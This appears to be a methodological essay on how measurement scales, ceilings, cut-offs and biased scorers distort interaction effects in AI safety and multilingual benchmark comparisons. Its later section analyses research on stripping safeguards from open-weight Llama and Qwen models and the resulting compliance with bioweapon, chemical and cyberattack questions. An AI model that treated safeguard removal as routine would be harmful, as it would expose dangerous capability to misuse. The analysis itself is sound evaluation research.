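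To be informative, a crossover also has to reflect the latent quantity of interest. When Anyanwu and colleagues switched prompts from English to Yoruba, the attack success rate rose for GPT-4o Mini and fell for Llama 3.1 8B. No change of scale can remove this interaction. But Llama understood very few of the Yoruba prompts, so its lower rate is little evidence of resistance to harmful requests. Wagenmakers and colleagues explicitly state the assumption that the measure is a monotone transformation of a single latent quantity. If the attack success rate depends on both resistance and comprehension, the rates can cross over even if resistance doesn't.

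### The smallest effect is always removable

Statisticians describe four rates like these with three effects. The group effect is the average gap between the groups, the stressor effect is the average change under stress, and the interaction is half the difference-in-differences. In the original fictional example, these effects are 15, 35 and 5 percentage points. Garcia-Marques and colleagues show that the smallest of the three is always removable.

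For the interaction, this is the same rule in another form. Write g₀ and g₁ for the gap without and with stress. The group effect is (g₁ + g₀) / 2 and the interaction is (g₁ − g₀) / 2. Since

(g₁ + g₀)² − (g₁ − g₀)² = 4g₀g₁,

the interaction is smaller than the group effect exactly when g₀ and g₁ have the same sign, which means that the groups don't change places. By the same algebra, the interaction is smaller than the stressor effect exactly when the stressor moves both groups in the same direction.

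When there is a crossover, one of the other two effects is the smallest, and its direction is uncertain instead of the interaction's. In the crossover example, the stressor effect is 20 points, the interaction is −10 and the group effect is 0, so the groups look equally safe on average. But group B looks less safe if we average the logarithms of the unsafe-response rates, and group A does if we average the logarithms of the safe-response rates. So we know which group the stressor affects more, but not which group is less safe overall.

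The comparison uses effect sizes in the original units, not p-values. With enough prompts, an interaction of half a percentage point can be highly significant and still be the smallest effect.

Garcia-Marques and colleagues advise researchers who want to demonstrate an interaction to make one of the other effects as small as possible. They describe two published memory experiments on word lists. In the first, lists of similar-sounding words were harder to remember, memory also differed between abstract and concrete words, and the interaction was the smallest of the three effects. In the second, participants repeated "the" while the words appeared. This eliminated the effect of similar sounds, but the interaction remained, so it was no longer the smallest effect.

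Another method is to match the groups' baseline performance. Wagenmakers and colleagues suggest testing whether older people forget faster by first measuring how long each person has to study to recall half of a list after an hour, and then using those study times while varying the delay. Before applying the stressor, a safety researcher could similarly look for sets of prompts that give both groups the same unsafe-response rate. But if one group gets harder prompts than the other, the researcher has to show that the two rates are still worth comparing.

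### No gap before stress

If matching gives two groups the same rate without stress, but their rates differ under stress, no monotone transformation can remove the interaction, because it keeps equal rates equal and unequal rates unequal. For example, suppose both groups start at 20%, and stress raises group A to 40% and group B to 60%. The gap is zero without stress and positive under stress on any scale.

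This only works if the starting rates are exactly equal. If group B really started at 21%, the groups would be in the same order in both conditions and the interaction would be removable. Wagenmakers and colleagues therefore call such interactions "borderline nonremovable". The same problem arises when a stressor seems to have no effect on one group.

A common mistake is to treat a non-significant difference as no difference. For example, suppose each group has 100 prompts:

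| Unsafe responses out of 100 | Without stress | With stress |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5 | 20 |
| Group B | 10 | 35 |

By the usual tests, the difference between groups A and B is not significant without stress but is significant with it. This does not show that a gap appeared under stress, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference without stress runs from about −2 to 12 percentage points, which is compatible with no gap and also with a large one. At the observed rates, group B was twice as likely as group A to give an unsafe response without stress and only 1.75 times as likely with it. The odds ratio barely changed, from 2.11 to 2.15.

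Showing that two rates are equal takes far more data than failing to show that they differ. If both rates are around 7%, a researcher needs about 5,000 prompts per group to estimate the difference to within one percentage point. Even then, the true rates could be 7% and 7.5%, which would make the interaction technically removable. But removing it would require a scale on which the step from 7% to 7.5% equals the step from 20% to 35%, and few people would find such a scale plausible.

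Garcia-Marques and colleagues ask researchers who claim no initial difference to show that the study had enough statistical power to detect one and that the null result replicates. Wagenmakers and colleagues add that Bayesian methods can measure the evidence for equality, which a p-value can't do. They are particularly suspicious of conditions so easy or so hard that everyone gets nearly the same score. In safety tests, this often means that neither group gives any unsafe responses before stress.

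### Three groups and three levels of stress

Larger studies can show that no change of scale would remove an interaction, even if no groups change places. The theory behind this is additive conjoint measurement. If we can give each group and each level of stress a number so that adding the two numbers puts all the results in the right order, there is a scale with no interaction.

Loftus illustrates this with two fictional experiments. Here are the numbers from the first, relabelled as unsafe-response rates in three languages:

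| | No stress | Mild stress | Severe stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language P | 10% | 35% | 40% |
| Language Q | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Language R | 50% | 70% | 90% |

The gap between P and R is 40 points without stress, 35 with mild stress and 50 with severe stress. But we can remove the interaction by giving P, Q and R the numbers 0, 4 and 6, giving the three levels of stress 0, 2 and 3, and replacing each rate with the sum of its two numbers. The sums are 0, 2 and 3 for P; 4, 6 and 7 for Q; and 6, 8 and 9 for R. They are in the same order as the nine rates, including the tie at 50%, and the languages are now the same distance apart at every level of stress.

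In the second experiment, P's rate under severe stress is 55% instead of 40%. The languages are still in the same order in every column, and more stress still means a higher rate in every row. Yet no scale removes this interaction. To see why, write p, q and r for the languages' numbers and n, m and s for those of no, mild and severe stress. R under mild stress (70%) is above Q under severe stress (65%), and Q without stress (45%) is above P under mild stress (35%). On an additive scale, this means that

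r + m > q + s and q + n > p + m.

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling q and m gives r + n > p + s. So R without stress should be above P under severe stress, but R is at 50% and P is at 55%. Measurement theorists call this check double cancellation. It needs at least three levels of each factor, and it can be run more times in larger studies. For example, a study with four groups and four levels of stress contains 16 three-by-three tables.

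Adding more levels of stress helps less when there are only two groups. Garcia-Marques and colleagues recommend using four levels, and argue that a curved scale is unlikely to explain the interaction if both groups' scores follow straight lines with different slopes. But if the rates are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in group A and 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% in group B, both lines are straight and their slopes differ, yet taking logarithms removes the interaction completely because group B's rate is always double group A's.

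In a real study the rates are estimates, so double cancellation could fail by chance. For decades, researchers had no statistical test for whether an interaction is removable, which greatly limited the use of Loftus's ideas. *The monotonic linear model* (2026), published in *Psychological Methods*, presents a test of whether an interaction is removable and to what extent. The test assumes only that the measure is a monotone function of the latent quantity.

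### How many psychologists knew

Wagenmakers and colleagues checked whether psychologists had noticed Loftus's argument after three decades. They found 144 articles that cited it, not counting Loftus's own, or about 4.5 a year. They also looked through 14 popular introductory statistics textbooks for psychology students, and none mentioned that a transformation can remove some interactions.

They also gave a questionnaire to 100 people, mostly graduate students and professors of psychology. Each participant saw graphs from three fictional experiments and read a conclusion about the underlying psychological process. In one version, young adults' recall fell more than older adults' as the delay grew, and the fictional researcher concluded that the delay affects young adults' long-term memory more. Participants tended to agree with such conclusions whether or not the interaction was removable.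 Only four of the 100 recognized the removable interaction. Some were attending a seminar on formal models in psychology, so psychologists in general might have done even worse.

Finally, they reviewed all 88 articles in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*, which contained 66 significant interactions between two factors with two levels each. They classified 4 as nonremovable, 20 as removable and 42 as borderline. For almost half of the 66, they had to judge from a graph because the article didn't report the necessary tests. None of the articles cited Loftus.

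It was harder to tell how many of these articles drew the wrong conclusion. One reported that recall increased more for young adults than for older adults over repeated tests. This describes what happened if "recall" means the share of items that people recalled, but if it means their ability to recall things, the conclusion depends on the scale. AI researchers can confuse two meanings in the same way when they write that a model's "safety" degrades more in one language than in another.

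### Removable does not mean unreal

An interaction can still matter even if some transformation removes it. A reviewer of the survey objected that if older people lose more of their learning in a week than younger people, this is worth knowing in itself. Wagenmakers and colleagues agreed, and said they were fine with interpreting interactions in the observed data. They objected to assuming that the same interaction exists in the underlying process.

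Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse on measurement*, make the same distinction with a fictional memory experiment. The recall rate falls by 0.30 among people who learned the material less well and by 0.16 among those who learned it better. Pedersen and colleagues accept that recall rates fell faster in the first group, but reject the claim that memory strength did, because the truth of that claim depends on which of many equally legitimate scales one picks. Replicating the experiment wouldn't settle the claim about memory strength, since it would only confirm the recall rates.

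In our original example, stress leads to 30 more unsafe responses per hundred prompts in group A and 40 more in group B. These increases don't depend on the latent scale, and they may be all that someone who wants to reduce harm needs to know. The claim that stress weakens the system's resistance more in group B needs a further argument about the scale.

Van Doorn, Aust and colleagues (2023), in *Bayes Factors for Mixed Models*, doubt that basing that argument on a better theory of the underlying process would settle the question. They imagine a psychologist who uses a detailed model of decision-making and finds that blurring words slows information processing more in older adults than in adolescents. The interaction might vanish if the psychologist looked at how fast neurons fire instead, and return at the level of the cells' chemistry. They think there may be no single correct scale, and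 that a finding on one scale doesn't automatically carry over to another.

The psychologist's finding could still be correct and useful as a statement about processing speed, but the psychologist has to say which level it is about. An AI developer also has several levels to choose from, such as the share of prompts a model refuses, the probability it assigns to a refusal on each prompt, and the activity inside the network that produces that probability. A stressor could affect two languages equally at one of these levels and unequally at another.

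## Floors, ceilings and cut-offs in safety scores

An unsafe-response rate can't go below 0% (the floor) or above 100% (the ceiling), so any curve that relates it to a system's resistance to harmful requests has to flatten near both ends. These limits cause two problems that need different remedies.

One effect is compression of the scores near a floor or ceiling. Suppose a stressor adds 1 to the log-odds of an unsafe response in every group. A rate of 50% rises to 73%, 5% rises to 12.5%, and 1% rises to only 2.7%. These increases differ widely in percentage points, but the rates stay in order with no ties, and converting them to log-odds makes the increases equal again.

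The other is saturation. If two systems give no unsafe responses, their scores are tied, and every function gives tied scores the same value. Choi (2026), in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, shows this with simulated exam results. Choi kept the questions the same and made the examinees more able until a quarter got everything right. Among the top fifth of examinees, the correlation between estimated and true rankings fell from about 0.54 to 0.28, and the number of distinct estimates fell from 369 to 43. Choi had hoped that a new scale with a fixed upper end would do better than the standard one, but it produced practically the same number of distinct estimates, because no scale could recover the information that the ceiling had removed from the data.

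A statistical model will often assign a number to a saturated score. When Choi reanalysed answers to five questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, people with perfect scores came out at 67%, 75% or 100% of full mastery, depending on the estimation method. Safety researchers have the same problem with zero unsafe responses, because the log-odds of 0% are minus infinity. A common fix is to add half a response to both the safe and unsafe counts. This gives a log-odds of −6.0 for 0 unsafe responses out of 200 and −7.6 for 0 out of 1,000, so the second system's odds of an unsafe response look like a fifth of the first's only because it got more prompts.

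The remedy for saturation is to change the test's difficulty. In earlier tests, many models scored almost perfectly when they had to find one sentence hidden in a long text. Kim and colleagues told the models that the sentence might not be there, and accuracy dropped sharply even on the task where it was always present, which left room for differences between languages to show. On their hardest task, listing the ten most common words in a long list, no model scored above 1%, which leaves almost nothing to compare.

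### Zero unsafe responses in both groups

Suppose a system gives no unsafe responses to 200 prompts. If its true unsafe-response rate is p and the prompts are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, we can set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) = 1.5%.

A system with a true rate of 1.5% would therefore get a perfect score on this test about one time in twenty. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts.

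The same arithmetic applies to a capability test where a model gets nothing right. Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, tested language models on grade-school maths problems in 15 languages. A very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, solved none of 100 problems in one of the languages, and they report a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 3.7%. (The limit is a bit higher than 3% because they used a two-sided interval.)

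Running the same prompts many times doesn't make a score much more precise. Enevoldsen and colleagues wrote 100 problem templates per language and made 20 versions of each with different names and numbers. Differences between templates accounted for 93% of the remaining variance in a model's score, and even an unlimited number of extra versions would have reduced the standard error by at most another 3.4%. Running twenty harmful requests ten times each gives 200 responses, but they are much weaker evidence than responses to 200 different requests.

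If two groups both score 0 out of 200, the difference between their true rates is probably no more than about 1.5 percentage points. But the ratio could be almost anything. Suppose the true rates are 0.1% in group A and 1% in group B. Both groups would get a perfect score about 11% of the time. Now suppose a stressor multiplies the odds of an unsafe response by 30 in each group:

| | True rate without stress | Likely result from 200 prompts | True rate with stress |
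|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.1% | 0 | 2.9% |
| Group B | 1% | 0 to 4 | 23.3% |

These groups didn't start out equal, and the odds ratio between them was 10 both with and without stress. But a researcher who happened to see 0% in both groups without stress might conclude that a 20-point gap had appeared where there was none before. As the previous section explained, no transformation can remove an interaction if the groups really start out equal.

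A score of zero in one group is enough to make it unclear whether a gap has widened or narrowed. *Evaluating Multilingual Long-Context Models for Retrieval and Reasoning* (2024) tested models on sentences hidden in long texts in five languages. With one hidden sentence, the best models were right about 96% of the time in English and 36% in Somali. With three, accuracy fell to 40% in English and 0% in Somali. The gap narrowed from 60 to 40 points, but accuracy in Somali could not have fallen by more than 36 points.

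On the log-odds scale, the gap with one sentence was about 3.8. With three it was larger than that if the true accuracy in Somali was below 1.5%, and smaller if it was above 1.5%. It would take about 190 questions without a single correct answer to be reasonably sure which. (The models in this test, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are now old, but the arithmetic is the same for any model that scores zero.)

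### A language gap that grows with input length

The study by Kim and colleagues had no zeros in its main result, so the problem there is compression. They hid a sentence containing a "magic number" in a book and asked models to report the number, using 26 languages and 50 examples per language at each of four lengths. The gap between the five languages with the largest Wikipedias and the five with the smallest grew from 11 points at the shortest length to 34 at the longest, and was 21 and 23 points at the two lengths in between.

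To express this gap on another scale, we need the accuracies themselves, which appear only as two lines on a graph. The graph's vertical axis runs from 40% to 100%, so at 128,000 tokens the top five languages must have scored between 74% and 100%, and the bottom five between 40% and 66%. At 8,000 tokens, the top five could have scored anywhere from 51% to 100%.

Here are three hypothetical sets of accuracies that fit these limits. The error ratio is the bottom five's error rate divided by the top five's.

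| Accuracy at 8,000 tokens, top and bottom five | Accuracy at 128,000 tokens | Difference | Gap in log-odds | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% and 87% | 80% and 46% | 11 to 34 points | 1.99 to 1.55 | 6.5 to 2.7 |
| 95% and 84% | 80% and 46% | 11 to 34 points | 1.29 to 1.55 | 3.2 to 2.7 |
| 90% and 79% | 80% and 46% | 11 to 34 points | 0.87 to 1.55 | 2.1 to 2.7 |

The gap tripled in percentage points in every row. On the other two scales, it shrank in the top row and grew in the bottom row. In the middle row, it grew in log-odds but not on the third scale.

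If the top five languages' error rate was e% at 8,000 tokens and f% at 128,000, the error ratio went from (e + 11) / e to (f + 34) / f, so it grew only if f was less than 34/11, or about 3.1, times e. The gap in log-odds must have widened if the top five languages scored below about 96% at 8,000 tokens, whatever the accuracies at 128,000. This is because two rates 34 points apart differ by at least 1.42 in log-odds, with the minimum at 33% and 67%, while two rates 11 points apart differ by less than that unless the higher one is above about 96%. If the top five languages scored above 96%, the gap could have widened or narrowed.

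This matters because Kim and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that developers use too little text in low-resource languages when they train models to handle long inputs. If the top five languages were close to the ceiling at the shorter length, the ceiling could have hidden part of their advantage, and a stressor that affected every language equally would have revealed it. The graph would probably show whether they were above or below 96%, but a table of the eight accuracies would have been better.

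(There is also a question about whether the stressor was the same size in every language, since models split languages into tokens differently. One of the Tamil documents was 42,124 tokens long for Gemini and 103,990 for Qwen. Kim and colleagues also ran the test with identical texts for all models, and say that this didn't change their conclusions significantly.)

### A language gap that narrows in larger models

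Enevoldsen and colleagues found that larger models have a smaller gap in maths between high- and low-resource languages, although model size is often treated as a stressor. They published every accuracy, so we can compare scales directly. Here are the seven Qwen2.5 models, with the average of the 14 other languages compared with English.

| Parameters | English | Other languages | Difference | Gap in log-odds | Error ratio |
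|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 38.6% | 3.0% | 36 points | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 56.0% | 17.0% | 39 points | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 3 billion | 81.5% | 50.7% | 31 points | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 7 billion | 92.1% | 72.3% | 20 points | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 14 billion | 95.0% | 83.8% | 11 points | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 32 billion | 97.4% | 88.5% | 9 points | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| 72 billion | 97.5% | 90.7% | 7 points | 1.4 | 3.7 |

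As models get larger, the gap in percentage points rises slightly and then falls a long way. The smallest model is near the floor in most languages, so its scores there can't be far below its English score, and the largest is near the ceiling in English. The error ratio more than doubles over the same range of sizes. The gap in log-odds halves between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters and then hardly changes.

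Enevoldsen and colleagues' own analysis was a logistic regression on 46 model configurations, so their result is in log-odds. They measured a language's resources by its number of pages in Common Crawl. For a model of about 7 billion parameters with reasoning switched off, the log-odds of a correct answer were 0.77 higher in a language with seven times as many pages. For a model 3.6 times as large, they were only 0.51 higher. This change, −0.265 before rounding, is the interaction between model size and language resources.

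They worried that this could be a ceiling effect. A quarter of their scores, each for one model in one language, were above 90%. If high-resource languages reach the ceiling first, low-resource languages will catch up even if larger models don't help them any more than they help other languages.

Log-odds stretch out differences near 100%, but they do so correctly only if 100% is the real ceiling. Suppose 3% of the questions have a wrong answer key, so that even a perfect model scores 97%. A model that really solves 99% of the problems in one language and 90% in another would then score 96.0% and 87.3%, which shrinks the gap in log-odds from 2.4 to 1.3. For a weaker model that solves 50% and 8.3%, the true and measured gaps are both 2.4. A gap that is the same for both models would therefore seem almost twice as large in the weaker one.

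The results show some sign of such a ceiling. Six configurations, from 4 to 72 billion parameters, all scored between 97.5% and 98.0% in English.

To check, Enevoldsen and colleagues ran the regression again without the models that did best in English:

| Models included | Number | Scores above 90% | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46 | 171 | −0.265 |
| Below 95% in English | 29 | 12 | −0.205 |
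| Below 90% in English | 20 | 0 | −0.188 |

They dropped whole models because dropping individual high scores would bias the result. A strong model would lose the languages it does best in and keep the others, which would change the gap that the regression estimates. For completeness, they also tried dropping only the individual high scores and got −0.245.

The interaction persisted in every version. Enevoldsen and colleagues conclude that the ceiling inflated the original estimate by roughly a quarter to a third and that the rest is genuine. I have more confidence in their conclusion that a genuine interaction remains than in their estimate of the inflation.

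The p-value for the 20 weaker models implies a 95% interval from about −0.27 to −0.10, which just includes the original estimate of −0.265. The weaker models also come from a different mix of families, so the ceiling may not be the only reason for the smaller estimate.

### Cut-offs turn small shifts into large ones

Many safety scores start as a number on a continuous scale, which a cut-off then turns into a yes or no. Questionnaires with five possible answers similarly make people round their attitude to one of them. A cut-off can create or remove a gap even when the difference between the underlying numbers stays the same.

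Suppose a model approves an application whenever "yes" is its more probable answer. For one application, the probability of "yes" is 54% if the applicant is a man and 51% if the applicant is a woman, so the model approves both. If a stressor lowers both probabilities by 2 points, to 52% and 49%, the model still approves the man but rejects the woman, although the gap in probability remains 3 points. If the stressor lowers both by another 4 points, the model rejects both applicants and the gap in its answers disappears.

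Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, quantized four models in seven ways and tested them on 13 benchmarks. Quantization saves memory by storing a model's internal numbers with fewer bits. In one benchmark, the model makes 70 hypothetical decisions about people of different genders and races, where "yes" is always good for the person. Quantization changed the probability of "yes" by similar amounts for every group, and the gaps between groups moved by less than 2 points. But when the models had to write out an answer, quantization tended to increase the disparities.

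The cut-off is probably only part of the explanation, because the tests also differed in other ways. In one of the written tests, the model had to pick which group should benefit or answer "Prefer not to answer". The disparity was the percentage of scenarios in which the model picked the most popular group minus the percentage in which it picked the least popular. For example, a model might choose women 60% of the time, men 30% and non-binary people 10% when it picks a gender. Its disparity would be 5 points if it picked in a tenth of the scenarios and 25 points if it picked in half. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that models declined to choose less often after stronger quantization, so the disparity could have grown even if their preferences stayed the same.

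In the other written test, the models predicted whether men and women had high incomes. Out of 28 combinations of model and quantization method, the gender gap rose significantly in six and fell significantly in three. Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of 6.1 points before quantization. A method called GPTQ changed this to 13.8 points at 8 bits and 0.2 points at 4 bits, although 4-bit quantization removes more precision. Such jumps would be expected if many of the probabilities were close to the cut-off, but the test had only 200 prompts and each model ran once, so some of them may be noise. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) describes the effects in this study as unpredictable.

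A model's written answers can be a better measure of bias than its probabilities. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that quantization made models less likely to assign a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence than to its opposite on a test of stereotypes, while their written answers became more stereotypical. They attribute the change in probabilities to the models becoming less certain about both sentences, and trust the written answers more. The probability measure also has a cut-off, since it counts which sentence is more probable and ignores by how much. The written answer is also what affects someone whose application a model rejects.

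Scorers also use cut-offs. To measure toxicity, Marcuzzi and colleagues had a classifier rate each response from 0 to 1, and counted the response as toxic if its rating was at least 0.5. In the fictional example below, the ratings in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and stress raises every rating by 0.1.

| | Groups A and B without stress | Groups A and B with stress | Gap |
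|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.5 | stays at 0.1 |
| Share rated 0.5 or higher | 2% and 16% | 16% and 50% | 14 to 34 points |
| Share rated 0.3 or higher | 50% and 84% | 84% and 98% | 34 to 14 points |

The gap more than doubles with one cut-off and shrinks by more than half with the other. A researcher who has kept the ratings can easily check whether a result depends on the cut-off by trying several.

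### Scorers that miss more in one group

So far we have assumed that the scorer works equally well for both groups. Suppose instead that it catches 90% of unsafe responses in group A but only 60% in group B, perhaps because group B's responses are in a language it handles less well. The scorer never flags a safe response. The true unsafe-response rate rises from 10% to 40% in both groups, so the true gap is always zero.

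| | Without stress | With stress |
|---|---|---|
| True rate in both groups | 10% | 40% |
| Measured rate in group A | 9% | 36% |
| Measured rate in group B | 6% | 24% |
| Measured gap | 3 points | 12 points |

The measured gap is the true rate multiplied by the difference between 90% and 60%, so it grows under any stressor that makes unsafe responses more common. The unsafe ratio stays at 1.5, but it still shows a gap that doesn't exist.

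False alarms have the opposite effect. Write s for the share of unsafe responses that the scorer catches and f for the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. If the true rate is p, then

measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p).

Suppose the scorer catches 90% of unsafe responses in both groups, but wrongly flags 2% of safe responses in group A and 12% in group B. With the same true rates as before, the measured gap shrinks from 9 points to 6, because there are fewer safe responses to wrongly flag under stress. False alarms also raise the floor, so a perfectly safe system would score 12% in group B. Converting the scores to log-odds doesn't correct for this, because the log-odds scale has its floor at 0%.

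The maths problems in Enevoldsen and colleagues' study are a real case of unequal scoring. Models had to put their final answer in a box, and an answer that the scoring program couldn't find counted as wrong. Models followed this format 94.5% of the time in German and 77.1% in Marathi. If format and correctness were unrelated, a model that solved 20% of the problems in both languages would appear to have a gap of 3.5 points, and one that solved 80% would appear to have a gap of 14. Enevoldsen and colleagues argue that giving the answer as requested is part of the task. That is reasonable for measuring how useful a model is in Marathi, but less so for measuring how well it does maths in Marathi.

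Excluding responses can distort scores in a similar way. Kim and colleagues excluded refusals and cases where a reasoning model ran out of tokens, so their accuracies cover only the remaining responses. If models ran out of tokens more often in some languages, and on harder examples, the accuracies for those languages would be too high.

If researchers know s and f, they can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

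p = (measured rate − f) / (s − f).

In the first example, this gives 36 / 0.9 = 40% for group A and 24 / 0.6 = 40% for group B. But to estimate s and f, people have to check a sample of responses in each group, with and without stress. The estimates are hardest to get near the floor. If 1% of responses are unsafe, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten unsafe ones. A scorer that catches nine of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

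Al Hakim and colleagues tested the safety of quantized models in English, Korean and Arabic, and report that safety deteriorated most outside English. A scorer would understate the deterioration in Korean if it missed more unsafe responses in Korean than in English, and overstate it if it classified garbled Korean as unsafe.

A scorer that treats the two groups differently also weakens the guarantee that a crossover interaction can't be removed. The proof in the previous section applied the same increasing function to both groups. With such a scorer, each group has its own function, so a higher measured rate in one group no longer implies a higher true rate. In the next example, the scorer again catches 90% of unsafe responses in group A and 60% in group B.

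| | True rate without stress | True rate with stress | Measured without stress | Measured with stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 40% | 9% | 36% |
| Group B | 20% | 50% | 12% | 30% |

In the true rates, group B is less safe by 10 points in both conditions, so there is no interaction in percentage points, but the measured rates cross over. A scorer with unequal detection rates can also hide a real crossover. Suppose it caught 60% of unsafe cases in group A and 90% in group B, and the true rates rose from 10% to 50% in A and from 20% to 40% in B. The measured rates would rise from 6% to 30% in A and from 18% to 36% in B, so group B would appear less safe in both conditions.

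A crossover, in which the stressor raises the measured rate in one group and lowers it in the other, is more robust. Each comparison is within a single group, so the true rates must have moved in the same directions as the measured ones, however much the scorer's accuracy differs between groups. This assumes that the scorer is more likely to flag an unsafe response than a safe one and works equally well with and without stress. The second condition can fail when the stressor changes the responses themselves. For example, heavy quantization might garble a model's writing so much that the scorer can no longer recognize harmful advice in it.

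## Gaps that grow because of how the score is built

A gap can widen because of how researchers turn labels into a score, even when a judge labels every response correctly. Some scores multiply one rate by another, and others count whether at least one of several attempts succeeds. Either calculation can turn a fixed difference between two systems into a growing one.

### Multiplying compliance by accuracy

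Dombrowski and colleagues wanted to know how much more dangerous an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, becomes when someone removes its safeguards. Ideally, they would have asked models realistic dangerous questions and compared their answers with experts' answers. But they knew of no such benchmark, and publishing one could itself be dangerous, so they measured two rates on separate sets of questions.

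- Compliance is the share of harmful questions that a model answers instead of refusing. There were 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and another AI model judged the responses.
- Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test with nearly 4,000 questions about related subjects. These questions are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. Dombrowski and colleagues also took whichever of the four options had the highest probability as the model's answer, so a refusal couldn't lower its accuracy.

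The score for effective dangerous capability is compliance times accuracy. The safety gap is the score without safeguards minus the score with them. Dombrowski and colleagues calculated it for Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion, and concluded that the gap widens with model size in both families.

Multiplying compliance by accuracy can by itself make the gap grow with model size. Suppose that every model, whatever its size, complies with 5% of harmful questions with its safeguards and 95% without them. Suppose also that larger models know more, so their accuracy is 85%, compared with 55% for smaller models.

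| | Accuracy | Score with safeguards | Score without safeguards | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 55% | 0.028 | 0.523 | 0.495 |
| Larger model | 85% | 0.043 | 0.808 | 0.765 |

The safety gap grows from about 0.50 to 0.77, although the gap in compliance is 90 percentage points in both models. If we write c₀ and c₁ for compliance with and without safeguards and a for accuracy, the reason is easy to see:

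safety gap = c₁a − c₀a = (c₁ − c₀) × a.

Anything that raises accuracy widens the gap in proportion.

How much the safety gap widens also depends on whether we correct for lucky guesses. On questions with four options, a model that knows nothing gets 25% right by guessing. We can correct for this by subtracting 25 points and dividing by the remaining 75, which turns 55% into 40% and 85% into 80%. The correction doesn't change the safeguards, but the gap becomes 0.36 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one, so it doubles instead of growing by about half.

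If we divide the scores instead of subtracting them, accuracy cancels out:

c₁a / c₀a = c₁ / c₀.

Removing the safeguards multiplies the score by 19 in both models, with or without the correction for guessing. Ratios are therefore suitable for measuring the effect of safeguards on a score computed by multiplication, provided accuracy is the same with and without the safeguards.

### Why the gap widened in Llama and Qwen

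The real models didn't have a fixed gap in compliance. Dombrowski and colleagues removed the safeguards using several methods, and the table below shows their biology results for the method in their headline graph. The accuracies were measured before the safeguards were removed, but removing them hardly changed accuracy except in the smallest Qwen model.

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance, with to without safeguards | Gap in compliance | Safety gap |
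|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 57% | 2% to 58% | 56 points | 0.32 |
| Llama 3B | 66% | 3% to 70% | 67 points | 0.45 |
| Llama 8B | 73% | 0% to 73% | 73 points | 0.53 |
| Llama 70B | 82% | 18% to 78% | 60 points | 0.49 |
| Llama 405B | 85% | 3% to 80% | 77 points | 0.65 |
| Qwen 0.5B | 51% | 74% to 51% | −23 points | −0.15 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 67% | 75% to 79% | 4 points | 0.03 |
| Qwen 7B | 75% | 43% to 98% | 55 points | 0.41 |
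| Qwen 32B | 81% | 20% to 95% | 75 points | 0.62 |
| Qwen 72B | 84% | 21% to 92% | 71 points | 0.60 |

The safety gap of the largest Llama is about twice that of the smallest. Its accuracy is 1.5 times as high and its compliance gap is 1.4 times as large. The safety gap is the product of the two, so higher accuracy accounts for roughly half of the widening. If the compliance gap had stayed at 56 points, the safety gap would have reached only 0.48.

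Measured as a ratio, the gap shows no sign of widening between these two models. Removing the safeguards multiplied compliance by 29 in the smallest Llama and by 27 in the largest. These ratios are imprecise, though, because compliance with the safeguards in place was only 2% and 3%. Rounding alone means the first ratio could be anywhere from 23 to 39.

Correcting for guessing makes the most difference when a model knows little. On the cyberattack questions, the smallest Llama was only 36% accurate. The correction raised the ratio of the largest Llama's safety gap to the smallest's from 2.6 to more than five.

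The 70-billion-parameter Llama (version 3.3 in the table) is an exception to the trend. It was more accurate than the 8B model but had a smaller safety gap, because it complied with 18% of the harmful questions even with its safeguards in place. Version 3.1 complied with 39%, and its safety gap was 0.34, hardly more than that of the 1B model. So a small safety gap can mean that removing the safeguards achieves little, but it can also mean that the safeguards were weak to begin with.

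For the same reason, a widening gap can be a sign of better safeguards. From the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to the 72-billion-parameter one, the score without safeguards rose from 0.53 to 0.77, while the score with them fell from 0.50 to 0.18. This fall accounted for more than half of the widening.

The negative gap for the smallest Qwen is probably a side effect of the removal. The model's accuracy fell from 51% to 45%, and its score for answering harmless trivia questions fell from 69% to 55%, so it seems to have become worse at answering questions in general.

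The conclusion that larger models expose more capability still holds. With its safeguards removed, the largest Llama complied with 80% of the questions about biological weapons and got 85% right on the knowledge test, compared with 58% and 57% for the smallest. Someone who wants to misuse a model gets more out of the larger one, and a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know that. The difference between the scores is a sensible measure of potential harm.

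A widening gap doesn't show that safeguards fail more easily in larger models. Showing this would require comparing the effort needed to remove them at each size, and Dombrowski and colleagues report that removal took relatively little computing at every size. Compliance after removal rose from 58% to 80% across the Llama models, but removal also damaged the small models more. The trivia score fell by 22 points in the smallest Llama and by 5 in the largest, and a damaged model may give useless answers even if its safeguards are gone.

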